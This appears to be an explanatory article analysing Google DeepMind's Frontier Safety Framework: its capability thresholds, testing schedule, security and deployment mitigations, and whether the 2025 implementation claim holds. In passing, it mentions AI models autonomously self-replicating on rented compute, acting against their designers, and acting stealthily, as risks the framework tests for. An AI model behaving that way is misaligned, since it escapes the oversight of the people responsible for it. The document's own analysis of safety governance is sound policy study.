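# Google DeepMind's 2024 pledge to implement its Frontier Safety Framework by early 2025

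## The May 2024 framework and its early-2025 target

The Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published on 17 May 2024, is the company's plan for detecting dangerous capabilities in its most advanced AI models and responding to them. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the plan in a company blog post, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, and wrote that they aimed to have it "fully implemented by early 2025". On 4 February 2025 the company replaced version 1.0 with version 2.0, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had implemented the Framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. Whether the company met its target depends on what the plan contained and exactly what the company had said it would do, which is less clear than the quoted phrase suggests.

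### Where such frameworks came from

AI developers began publishing plans of this type in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic (2023), a rival developer, released its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, arguing that more capable models would bring increasingly severe risks. It was concerned that people could misuse a model catastrophically, for example to make biological weapons, or that a model could cause catastrophic destruction by acting on its own against its designers' intentions.

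METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave a general definition a week later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had been advising several parties on the idea. Under its definition, a developer specifies how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or scaling them up until those protections improve. Nobody has to predict when a danger will arrive, because the developer tests as it goes and bases its precautions on the results. METR thought that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It saw the policies as a first step that worried companies could take by themselves.

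The British government was promoting the same approach under the name Responsible Capability Scaling, which Anthropic welcomed in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed eight months after Anthropic. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the seven-page document behind the blog post, adopted the British term, cited all of these forerunners in a footnote and thanked METR for its expertise.

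The Framework covers a larger company than its forerunners did. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), a summary of work by the company's safety researchers, points out that it applies to all of Google, which runs many separate deployments of its models, while a smaller company might have one chatbot and one API. This matters for the early-2025 target because putting a policy into practice across such an organisation is more work than writing it.

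### The three parts of version 1.0

The Framework starts from critical capability levels. A critical capability level is a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody does anything to mitigate it. To set one, the company's researchers trace the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm in some field and then work out the least a model would have to be able to do to play its part. They count abilities that a model could gain through any reasonably foreseeable extra training (fine-tuning) or supporting software (scaffolding), so a model does not fall below a level merely because it needs a few added tools to get there. Google DeepMind set seven levels in four fields:

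- Autonomy level 1: the model can obtain resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented computers.
- Bio amateur enablement level 1: the model gives a non-expert significant help in developing a known biological threat.
- Bio expert enablement level 1: the model gives someone with a doctorate or more significant help in developing a new biological threat that could cause a very severe incident.
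- Cyber autonomy level 1: the model can carry out opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations with no human doing any of the work.
- Cyber enablement level 1: the model enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as one that disrupts critical national infrastructure.
- Machine learning R&D level 1: wide use of the model could significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.
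- Machine learning R&D level 2: the model could do the whole of AI research and development at a fraction of what human labour costs.

All seven levels concern misuse, including the autonomy level, which is about people misusing a model that can act for long periods without help. The company listed protection against a model that itself works against humans under "Future work".

The framework also calls for early warning evaluations, tests meant to show that a model is approaching a critical capability level before it gets there. A model that meets a test's "pass" condition has reached the alert threshold, which triggers a response. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute measures scale by combining model size, data, computing power and algorithmic progress. The company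 roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

Since a model could cross a level between two rounds of testing, the tests need a safety buffer. Under the company's rule, a model should trigger the alert at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, before it reaches the level. If a model would reach some level at 60 units of effective compute, the alert has to go off by 10 units. If the company tests the model at 9 units and sees no alert, the next test is due at 54, where the alert should go off while the model is still slightly below the level. It is hard to know, for an ability that no model yet has, which easier tasks a model will master one full interval earlier. The scheme also assumes that ability grows fairly smoothly with scale. In May 2024 the company wrote about these tests mostly in the future tense.

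Finally, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which can include two sets of mitigations. Security mitigations protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them may be able to remove its safeguards. They range from level 0, ordinary industry controls such as multi-factor authentication, to level 4, at which people generally cannot access the weights at all. Deployment mitigations limit misuse of a model in service. They range from level 0, the usual safety training and filters, to level 3, which would give high confidence that nobody can access the dangerous capability. Google DeepMind called the technical means of reaching level 3 an open research problem. If an alert came before suitable mitigations were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols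 such as more precise tests. Version 1.0 contains no table matching capability levels to mitigation levels, and a model at cyber autonomy level 1 does not automatically require security level 1.

### What the company said it would do by early 2025

Dragan and colleagues wrote in the blog post, "We aim to have this initial framework fully implemented by early 2025." Google DeepMind used almost the same sentence on the first page of the framework document and under "Future work", but left out "fully" both times. It added that it expected this date to fall well before the risks materialised.

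The missing "fully" may be a drafting accident, since the company published both texts together and there is no sign that it meant to set two targets. But the wording affects what counts as meeting the target. "Fully implemented" requires every part to be working by the date, so a company with excellent tests for cyberattacks but none for machine learning research would fail. "Implemented" could mean only that the company regularly runs its new models through the procedure, even if some parts are missing.

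Press coverage produced a third, much weaker wording. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported for the news site Semafor on the day of release that the company "plans to start implementing its auditing tools by 2025". This describes only a start, and only on the testing part of the plan, without the mitigations. On a literal reading, the company had more or less met this target before it published anything, because Dragan and colleagues mentioned that their team had already built a suite of dangerous-capability tests and tried it on the company's best models. The wording is a reporter's paraphrase, so it should not count for much against what the company itself wrote, but a reader who knew the plan only from the news would have expected far less of Google DeepMind by early 2025 than a reader of the blog.

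In the May 2024 document, Google DeepMind said it was already piloting this initial version of the framework. Since a pilot is in some sense implementation, the early-2025 target would be meaningful only if it referred to a later stage, most naturally one in which the trial was over and the procedure was routine. The pilot was still running in August 2024, when Shah and colleagues wrote that they were working out which mitigations should go with which capability levels, and that this was a high priority for future versions.

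It is unclear whether the target included writing the mitigation plans. The document lists this work among the issues for later versions, which suggests that "this initial framework" could be complete without it. But the blog post lists "Applying a mitigation plan" as one of the Framework's three key components, and it is difficult to see how a company could fully implement that component before writing the plans. The date is also vague, though this is less of a problem because February 2025 is clearly early 2025 and the summer is not.

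### An aim or a pledge

All three of the company's sentences begin with "We aim". Stein-Perlman (2024) made this wording the centre of his critique, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, posted the day after the release. He correctly observed that the document often uses "aim" but never uses "commit". The word "commit" does appear in the blog post, but only in connection with Google's AI Principles, an older and more general set of values.

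Stein-Perlman also objected that the testing schedule was only an aim and that no test result triggered any particular safety measure. The company had not committed to publishing its results or announcing when a model reached a threshold, and it was only "exploring" a role for outsiders. The thresholds seemed high to him, though he thought nobody could call them too high without knowing which mitigations went with them. His most serious criticism was that the Framework was not precise enough for the company to commit to. The company could have promised to run the tests regularly, but the Framework did not define a set of responses it could promise. He found the details about testing reasonable and thought it helpful for a company to talk about its plans, but he didn't think it deserved much credit for doing so without commitments.

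Other companies had used firmer language. Anthropic said the most notable feature of its policy was a "commitment to pause" scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, a comparison of the frameworks, quotes Anthropic calling its policy "a public commitment", while OpenAI calls its own "a living document" and Google DeepMind calls its own "a set of protocols".

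Shah and colleagues, who worked at the company, agreed that critics had "accurately" noted the lack of commitments. They explained that the science was at an early stage and best practices would have to evolve. They cared about whether the work got done, and pointed out that they had run and reported dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 1.5, which they considered sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. A senior member of staff replied to Stein-Perlman's post that the company preferred to try the Framework out for a while and fix any problems, and praised Google's leadership for thinking carefully about which commitments it was willing to make. If the leadership was that careful, it probably chose the word "aim" deliberately.

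This defence did not satisfy a commenter under the forum version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, who called the plan "a list of vague IOU's" and argued that a promise to take some unspecified action after an alert is hardly better than no promise. That seems a fair criticism of the mitigations but a less fair one of the whole plan, because the testing part had intervals and a buffer that outsiders could in principle hold the company to.

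Other points count in the company's favour on the date. It called the Framework exploratory from the start. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models", and if that was true, a delay of some months would have added little risk. That was the company's own judgement about the models of May 2024, and it becomes less reliable with each new model. Nothing in the plan required a deadline, so a company that wanted only good publicity could have left the date out and given its critics nothing to check.

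"Pledge" therefore slightly overstates what Google DeepMind wrote. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety and alignment team, discussed commitments with Wiblin in December 2025 on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He described a commitment as writing down an action and undertaking not to change one's mind, like tying oneself to the mast. Shah, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, thinks companies should mostly avoid this because researchers' view of the best action keeps changing. By his definition, the 2024 wording did not make the early-2025 target a commitment.

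Google DeepMind described implementation by early 2025 as an aim. Had it pledged to implement "this initial framework" by then, an incomplete Framework in the spring of 2025 would be a broken promise whatever the reason, and replacing the text before finishing the old version would need some justification. Because the company stated an aim, a missed date is a disappointment, and a revised text is what it had told everyone to expect. The company would fail by its own standard if it made no serious effort or let the date pass without comment.

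Google DeepMind stated in February 2025 that it had implemented the Framework, which makes the distinction less important than Stein-Perlman's critique might suggest. Whether that statement is true doesn't depend on calling the original target an aim.

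## What full implementation would have required

Version 1.0 describes eight things that Google DeepMind would have had to set up. Tests for each capability level, a schedule for running them, a safety buffer, and enough effort by the testers to find out what a model can really do apply all the time. The response plan, the pause if protections are not ready, the security levels and the deployment levels apply only when a model sets off an alert. Turning the text into a checklist takes some interpretation, because the company did not present it as one and rarely said what the finished version of an item would look like.

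### Tests for every capability level

Google DeepMind needed at least one alert threshold for each of the seven critical capability levels. For each threshold, it would have had to choose the tasks, set the result that counts as a pass, and state in writing that this result triggers a response. Tests without a pass condition cannot set off an alert, though a company can still learn a lot about a model from them.

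One set of tests could cover both machine learning levels as long as models stay well short of the lower one, since a model that cannot speed up AI research can hardly automate all of it. The two biology levels are harder to combine, because helping an amateur with a known pathogen takes different knowledge from helping a specialist with a new one.

Stein-Perlman complained in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* that the framework has nothing on how the company would turn the warning signs into tests. Outsiders can see whether it has done so only if it publishes the tests, and they would need the thresholds as well as the scores. If a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, they could not tell whether that was alarming without knowing whether the alert threshold was 30% or 80%.

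The score also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that refuses to write an attack program, or fails because it can't run code, may succeed once someone removes the refusal or adds the tool. The capability levels include what a model could do after such foreseeable changes, so testers have to make the changes themselves, which researchers call capability elicitation. The company listed this under "Future work", saying it was equipping its evaluators with state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating its models. Because those techniques keep improving, the work has no fixed endpoint. A workable standard would be for testers to try at least the methods a skilled outsider is likely to have before the next round of testing. Other researchers could judge whether testers had done so from a detailed description of the tests, but not from the scores alone.

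### The safety buffer

To meet its own standard for the buffer, Google DeepMind had to be confident that a model would pass the tests before coming within one testing interval of a capability level. The item is done when the company has written down good reasons for that confidence. Dragan and colleagues mentioned that such reasons could come from technical methods for estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, or from predictions by expert forecasters.

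Outsiders could read and criticise that reasoning. Nobody can check the buffer by observation until a model reaches a level, and even then the check would require test results from one interval earlier.

The rule also seems to have a gap. It calls for new tests after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning, but a model can make both kinds of progress at once. Suppose a model has gained fivefold in effective compute and had ten weeks of fine-tuning since its last test. Neither condition makes a new round due, although the two gains together might take the model further than one full interval. A careful company would set its thresholds low enough to allow for this, but version 1.0 does not mention it.

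### When a round of tests falls due

Suppose a new model uses twice as much training compute as the last model the company tested, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as productive. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6, so a round of tests is due under the rule on effective compute. These numbers are only illustrative. The company did not publish a formula, and real estimates depend on scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute.

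Albergotti reported the rule as a sixfold increase in the compute used for training. Under his version, nobody would have to test the model in this example until the company had trained it with three times as much compute. The difference affects what outsiders can check, because they can sometimes estimate how much compute went into a model but would have to learn from the company how much it gained from better algorithms.

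Google DeepMind's framework called for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a wider interval than Anthropic's (fourfold) or OpenAI's (twofold). Under these rules, if effective compute rose 36-fold, Google DeepMind would run two rounds of tests and OpenAI would run five.

The time rule is simpler because anyone can follow it on a calendar. Suppose Google DeepMind fine-tuned a model continuously from 17 May 2024, the day it published version 1.0. Rounds of tests would have fallen due on 17 August, 17 November and 17 February. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates version 2.0 to 4 February 2025, so two rounds would have fallen due before the company replaced the text, and a third thirteen days later.

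The count of rounds depends on the start date, which the company did not specify. It had tested Gemini 1.5 before it published the Framework. If it counted from an earlier round that ended on, for example, 4 May 2024, a third round would have been due on the day version 2.0 came out. Two rounds is therefore a cautious minimum for a model in continuous development.

It is also unclear what "fine-tuning progress" means for a deployed model that nobody is retraining. Such a model can still become more dangerous as people find better prompts and tools for it. Rohin Shah, replying under *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, said the company had meant the three-month rule to cover this case too, and he blamed poor wording. By his account, a released model needs regular tests even if its weights never change.

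Another commenter there said that if several large teams and dozens of research projects are all fine-tuning highly capable models, it may be quite difficult to ensure that they all comply. Version 1.0 refers to "our models" without specifying which ones need their own round of tests and which can rely on the results for a closely related model. A complete record would have to specify this and give a date for each round.

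### After an alert

Google DeepMind's response plan after an alert has to reflect the capability level in question, the test results, any other risks the review finds, and how the company intends to deploy the model. Version 1.0 does not say who writes the plan, who approves it, or how quickly. Because the plan depends on these details, the company could prepare only a procedure before an alert, with named people, a deadline, and some agreement on what a plan must contain. Outsiders would not see this procedure unless the company described it.

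If protections are not ready in time, the company can run more precise tests instead of pausing. This is reasonable because a test with a large buffer will sometimes go off when the model is still far from the danger, and a more precise test can show this. It also lets the company keep going after every alert, as long as it can produce a more precise test that the model does not pass.

Whichever option the company takes, the stated purpose is that no model should reach a critical capability level without appropriate security, and that the company should not deploy a model at such a level without appropriate deployment mitigations. Security has to be ready earlier because a model can reach a level during training, and its weights are worth stealing from then on. Limits on misuse by customers aren't needed until customers have access. Shah confirmed in his reply that "deployment" means external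 deployment unless the text says otherwise, so the hold on deployment would not by itself stop Google's own staff from using the model.

### The security and deployment levels

The five security levels are roughly matched to a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google DeepMind cited RAND's interim report of 2023. In its final report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) defined the levels by the attackers they can probably stop, after interviewing 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies. Google DeepMind's levels are:

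- Security level 0, status quo: ordinary industry controls, including secure software development and red-team tests, in which friendly experts attack the company's systems to find weaknesses.
- Security level 1, controlled access: fewer people can reach the raw weights of the most valuable models, the company keeps development models apart from production models, and nobody can forge the record of where a model came from. This is about RAND level 3, which can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
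- Security level 2, lockdown of unilateral access: nobody outside the core research team can get at the raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need. This is about RAND level 3 to 4.
- Security level 3, high-trust developer environments: developers who have access can use it only from tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging. This is about RAND level 4, which can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers.
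- Security level 4, advanced protection: people generally cannot access the weights at all, even jointly. Models run on dedicated hardware with confidential computing, which protects the weights while the chips are using them. This is about RAND level 5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Some copies of version 1.0 show "RAND L3.5" for security level 1, including *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a plain-text copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. RAND has no such level, and the 5 is a footnote number.

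The four deployment levels limit what users can do with a model:

- Deployment level 0, status quo: safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse.
- Deployment level 1, mitigations targeting the critical capability: the company directs the usual industry safeguards at the specific dangerous ability and has red teams check them periodically.
- Deployment level 2, safety case with red-team validation: the company writes a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why the model's severe risks are acceptably low. It uses this to set a target for how robust the safeguards must be, and deploys the model only after showing that they meet it. This level also calls for some monitoring of internal use and for security level 2.
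- Deployment level 3, prevention of access: nobody can access the dangerous capability at all, with high confidence, and the company tightly restricts and monitors internal use.

Google DeepMind called the deployment measures "illustrative" and expected to tailor them to each use and risk, so it could reach a deployment level with measures not on the list.

The company did not say where it stood on the security scale in May 2024. Stein-Perlman took the label "status quo" to mean that Google was at level 0, which disappointed him because he had assumed it was around level 2 or 3. Shah replied that Google already did some of what RAND expects at its level 3, such as running an insider-threat programme and advanced red-teaming. That puts some of Google's practice above level 0, but it does not establish that Google had reached security level 1, because RAND warns that extra investment against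 one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere.

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI about data centres and model weights, the speaker noted that no company publicly states its security level. The speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing RAND level 2 and moving to level 3. If that is right, and it is only one person's guess, a typical leading laboratory would be just short of Google DeepMind's security level 1.

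### The checklist

| Component | What version 1.0 calls for | What would count as done | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Early warning evaluations with a "pass" condition | Tasks and a fixed alert threshold for all seven capability levels | Only what the company publishes; scores mean little without thresholds |
| Testing schedule | A round at every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | A dated record of rounds for every model in scope, with no interval missed | Test dates, if the company gives them; the 6x rule also needs its internal estimates |
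| Safety buffer | Alerts at least one interval before a model reaches a level | Written reasons for confidence in each threshold | The reasoning, if published; no direct check until a model reaches a level |
| Capability elicitation | Tests that reflect foreseeable fine-tuning and tools | Testers try what a skilled outsider could soon try | A fair amount, from a detailed description of the tests |
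| Response plan (after an alert) | A plan based on the capability level, the results and the deployment | Beforehand, a procedure with people and deadlines; afterwards, a plan for each alert | Nothing, unless the company announces the alert |
| Hold (after an alert, if protections are not ready) | A pause in deployment or development, or additional protocols | Someone has the authority to stop a launch or a training run, and uses it when necessary | Perhaps a delayed release, with no way to tell the reason |
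| Security levels 0 to 4 | The appropriate level before a model reaches a capability level | Unclear, because the text does not say which level is appropriate | Very little; companies keep most security details secret |
| Deployment levels 0 to 3 | The appropriate level before external deployment | Unclear, for the same reason | Some safeguards, by trying the product; a safety case only if published |

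Most of the last column depends on what the company is willing to publish. This problem is common in the industry. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that it is often unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks, and proposes that independent reviewers check.

### The missing link between capabilities and protections

Two entries in the table are marked "unclear" because version 1.0 does not match protections to capability levels. The missing mapping would need only fourteen entries, a security level and a deployment level for each of the seven capability levels.

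The framework does not specify which security level each dangerous capability requires, so one cannot say whether the company was ready for any particular danger. At cyber autonomy level 1, for example, a model could attack poorly defended organisations by itself. If security level 1 is appropriate for a model about to reach that point, Google may have had much of what it needed in 2024. If security level 3 is appropriate, every developer with access to the weights would have to move to a special workstation.

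The company listed the mapping of mitigations to capability levels as future work. But Dragan and colleagues wrote that they would continue calibrating specific mitigations to those levels "as we pilot the Framework", so the mapping was part of the pilot, which should have ended by the target date. Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each capability level in February 2025, in the version that replaced the original text.

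### Three readings of "fully implemented"

Full implementation could be read as having the tests and procedures running. The company would have thresholds for all seven levels, test its models on schedule, and have people who knew what to do after an alert. Until an alert came, it would need no protections beyond those it already had. This reading fits version 1.0 of the framework fairly well, since testing is the part it describes in enough detail to carry out. It fits the blog post less well, because the post emphasizes mitigation plans.

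A more demanding reading also requires mitigations to be ready for use. The company would know which mitigations each capability level needs and could apply them before a model reached that level. This reading gives the word "fully" some meaning and is probably closer to what an ordinary reader of the blog post would have expected. But the mapping from capability levels to mitigations is missing, and without it nobody can say whether the mitigations a model would need are ready.

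Read most strictly, the pledge required every listed measure to be in place by early 2025, up to security level 4 and deployment level 3. Nobody could have met that target. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving its level 5, the rough equivalent of security level 4, was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. It also judged that confidential computing, which security level 4 relies on, was not ready for production use in mid-2024. More than two years after Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the framework, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) was still proposing a design for data centres that would meet level 5. Google DeepMind itself described deployment level 3 as an open research problem.

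The text does not support the strictest reading either. Version 1.0 presents the security table as measures that "may be applied", and the company picks among them according to the risk. When Google DeepMind later matched security to capabilities, in February 2025, its highest recommendation was RAND level 4. Faulting the company for lacking security level 4 at that point would hold it to a goal it never set.

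That leaves the first two readings, and the choice between them depends on how much credit a company should get for steps it has not yet had to take.

### Steps that apply only after an alert

A rule of the form "if a model reaches the threshold, do this" is satisfied whenever no model reaches the threshold. A hospital that has never had a power cut has complied with a rule to switch to its generator during power cuts, even if it has no generator. Similarly, if no Google model set off an alert before February 2025, the company complied with version 1.0's provisions on response plans, holds and extra mitigations, whether or not it had done any work on them.

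Much depends on the tests, because the company chooses the tasks and the pass conditions and so determines how often the conditional steps apply. If the tests were too hard to pass, or testers did not get the most out of a model, there would be no alerts, and the company would have a perfect record on every step that an alert should trigger. This could happen in good faith if a team overestimated how difficult a task has to be before success on it is worrying.

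There are still decent arguments for ignoring readiness. Under version 1.0, the company will write the response plan when a model reaches the threshold, and the buffer is meant to leave time for that. If the company is caught unprepared, it can pause. Early preparation also has drawbacks. Dragan and colleagues warned that stronger protections may slow innovation and make useful capabilities less accessible, and a company that builds safeguards years ahead may find that it guarded against the wrong thing.

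Google DeepMind did list preparing mitigation plans "in advance" among the core components of the approach it was following. But the alert comes before a model reaches the capability level, so a plan the company writes after the alert could still be in advance of the danger.

I think the stronger argument is about time.

The buffer may be as short as three months of fine-tuning, and some protections take far longer to build. New filters might take weeks, but special workstations for every developer, or dedicated hardware for training and serving models, would take much longer. RAND considers "a few years" a short time in which to climb several security levels, and it advises organisations trying to climb that fast to start early on the measures they cannot put in place quickly. A company that waited for the alert before starting on these measures would usually be too late and would have to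 rely on the pause.

The pause would then come at the worst time commercially, when a strong new model is nearly ready for release. Version 1.0 lets the company run a more precise test instead, which becomes more tempting the less prepared the company is.

Full implementation should include readiness, but only for work the company could not finish between an alert that a model was nearing a dangerous capability level and the model reaching that level. By early 2025, the company would have needed working tests and procedures, a decision about which protections each capability level required, and a start on the slow security work for the levels that models were likely to reach first. It would not have needed finished safeguards for every capability on the list. This standard is somewhat stricter than the wording of version 1.0, and a defender of the company could fairly reply that the text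 never spelled it out.

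## What Google DeepMind said in February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind announced version 2.0 of the Framework in a blog post, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). In a single sentence of the post, the company reported that it had "implemented the Framework in our safety and governance processes" for evaluating its most advanced models, such as Gemini 2.0, then Google's newest model family. It presented version 2.0 as a result of "this work", and the rest of the post covered the new version.

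### The claim

In its February 2025 post, Google DeepMind announced that it had implemented the Framework but didn't mention the early-2025 target. It also left out the word "fully", but that matters less because the company had already omitted the word from the framework document in May 2024. Google DeepMind didn't list the steps it had completed, give test dates, or say whether any model had set off an alert.

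The claim also covers only processes for evaluating models. Read literally, it means staff tested models for dangerous capabilities and someone with authority considered the results. If that is true, the framework was fully implemented in the sense that its tests and procedures were running. The claim does not show whether the company had prepared any protections.

The sentence presumably refers to version 1.0. Google was already releasing Gemini 2.0 in stages, so it is unlikely to have evaluated the model under a version published that day, although staff may have worked from drafts. Version 1.0 did not assign protections to capability levels, so the company had no complete set of published mitigation plans to implement.

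The phrase "this work" is also vague. Just before it, the company mentions both implementing the framework and collaborating with experts in industry, academia and government, and either could have led to the revision. The company gives no example of something that staff tried under version 1.0 and found unworkable.

### Google's other statements that spring

*Responsible AI*, a post on Google's blog the same day, repeats the sentence, changing only the description of the processes to "our Google DeepMind safety and governance processes". Google probably added the name because "our" alone would have been unclear on its blog. Since the Framework applies to all of Google, the change could also mean that only Google DeepMind had implemented it.

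Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published that month, covers how the company manages AI risks. Google gives the Framework a short entry in a list of policies and notes that it recently updated the text. The report describes launch reviews in general terms, saying that executives with expertise in responsible AI look at test results, mitigations and risks before deciding whether to launch. Its example of dangerous-capability testing is the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google tested for self-proliferation (roughly, the ability to spread copies of itself), offensive cybersecurity, child safety harms and persuasion. The report discusses Gemini 2.0 in other contexts, such as its usefulness in automating tests.

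In the same report, Google gives more detail about its safety work on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of molecules. Staff consulted more than 50 outside experts, assessed the risks and benefits, and took the assessment to a council of senior colleagues for review. A similar paragraph about Gemini 2.0 and the Framework would have been far more informative than the sentence in the blog post. Google also reports that Gemma, its family of open models, stayed within "acceptable thresholds" for large-scale harms under its internal policies. The thresholds covered chemical and biological risks, among others, but Google gives no numbers for them and doesn't connect them with the Framework.

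Semafor interviewed two senior staff for *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, said that tests and mitigations have to evolve because models now become more capable when given extra computation during use, and because agents that use tools and take on more tasks are arriving. Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, saw some good news in reasoning models, which may show more of how they reach an answer, like a pupil explaining their thinking in an exam. The article doesn't report either of them saying which steps the company had completed. Semafor had reported in May 2024 that the company planned to start using its auditing tools by 2025, but the 2025 article doesn't mention that plan.

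In April, the OECD published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they apply a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. Google (2025) answered the questions about the Framework by repeating version 2.0 nearly word for word. It said it evaluates its models for the same four risks as in the February report. The list overlaps with version 1.0 on autonomy and cyberattacks but omits biology and machine learning research. Google introduced the list with "such as", so it may have tested for more. In the same month, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that the company regularly evaluates its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. This supports the claim that testing had become routine, but adds no detail.

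The most informative statement came from a job advertisement. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah (2025) described one of his team's two themes as the "development and implementation" of the Framework, so some of the work was still going on later in February. That is unsurprising for a plan that keeps changing, but he also listed six things he hoped the team would accomplish by the end of 2025. One was to develop mitigations and sketch a safety case for misuse, which staff could "quickly" make concrete once a dangerous capability appeared. Another was to develop more tests for whether a model could reason about its own situation and act stealthily. He guessed that the team would accomplish four or five of the six.

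The team apparently did not yet have even a sketch of a safety case for misuse at the target date. This broke no rule, because Version 1.0 let the company write its response plan after an alert. But Shah wanted the sketch ready beforehand so that staff could complete it quickly, which suggests he thought starting from nothing after an alert might take too long. If full implementation includes preparation that would take longer than the time between an alert and the danger, the sketch seems to be an unfinished part of that implementation.

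### What version 2.0 added

The revised text is indirect evidence about implementation. People who try to apply a plan usually find out which parts are missing, and Google DeepMind filled several of the gaps in version 1.0. The largest was the missing link between capabilities and protections. For security, the company dropped its own scale of five levels and recommended a level on RAND's scale for each capability that people could misuse:

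| Capability level in version 2.0 | RAND level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1: significant help for a poorly resourced group towards a mass-casualty chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | 2 | A leak could do great damage, but such groups are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Cyber autonomy 1: much cheaper attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example through full automation | 2 | Stolen weights could enable attacks at scale, but defences may improve too |
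| Cyber uplift 1: high-impact attacks at a tenth of the cost or less | 2 | Severe attacks could become more frequent, but defences may improve too |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1: substantially faster AI progress, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | 3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones |
| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1: full automation of AI research at a competitive cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon go far beyond the other levels |

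In version 1.0's terms, RAND level 3 is roughly security level 1, and RAND level 4 is roughly security level 3. RAND level 2 is therefore below security level 1, the first step above the old "status quo". Shah had said in 2024 that Google already did some of what RAND expects at level 3, so it may well have had most of what it now recommended for the first three rows. Only the two machine learning levels clearly called for slow new security work. Google DeepMind wrote that building the security it thought might be necessary "will take time" and urged the whole field to speed up, but it did not report its own progress.

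Stein-Perlman, who had criticised version 1.0, commented in February 2025 that the recommended security levels were low. The reasoning for the CBRN level has a weak point, which is the assumption that whoever steals the weights will also misuse them. A poorly resourced group probably can't break into Google, but a capable thief could, and might then sell or publish the weights. Google DeepMind mentions the danger of leaks in the same entry but still recommends level 2. However, higher security slows research, and the company presents its recommendations as minimums that its actual practice may exceed.

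For deployment, the company replaced its four levels with a single procedure for any model that reaches a misuse capability level. Staff develop safeguards, test how robust they are, and write a safety case that considers the likelihood and severity of misuse. A governance body inside the company must find the safety case adequate before the model goes into general availability, meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions. After release, staff update the safety case as red teams find weaknesses and the company's understanding of the threats changes.

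This procedure comes from deployment level 2 of version 1.0. In a footnote, Google DeepMind explains that every critical capability deserves it and that it also covers risks that would require level 3, complete prevention of access. A model at any misuse level now needs at least a safety case, whereas under version 1.0 the company could have decided that level 1 was enough. But the new rule restricts only general availability, and the new definition of that term excludes experimental and restricted releases. Under version 1.0, the company aimed to keep a dangerous model out of every external deployment until suitable mitigations were ready.

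Version 2.0 also specifies who may approve a response plan, which version 1.0 did not. It gives three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council will also periodically review the Framework's implementation. Dragan and colleagues describe it as a body that analyses risks from AGI (AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks) and recommends safety measures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads the council. King co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council with Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer. By April, that council was already part of the ordinary release process. Google reported that month that the council reviews early assessments of new capabilities and later test data, and that its decisions inform releases.

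These councils make the February claim more believable, because a procedure with named committees is easier to run than one that leaves open who decides. But they are not independent. Legg and King were among the leaders who oversaw the development of version 1.0, and King also helped lead version 2.0 and co-wrote the blog post that set the target. People in their position know the Framework well and can get things done, but they would be reviewing their own project. The company also did not report that the AGI Safety Council had reviewed the implementation before February 2025, and version 2.0 describes that review in the future tense.

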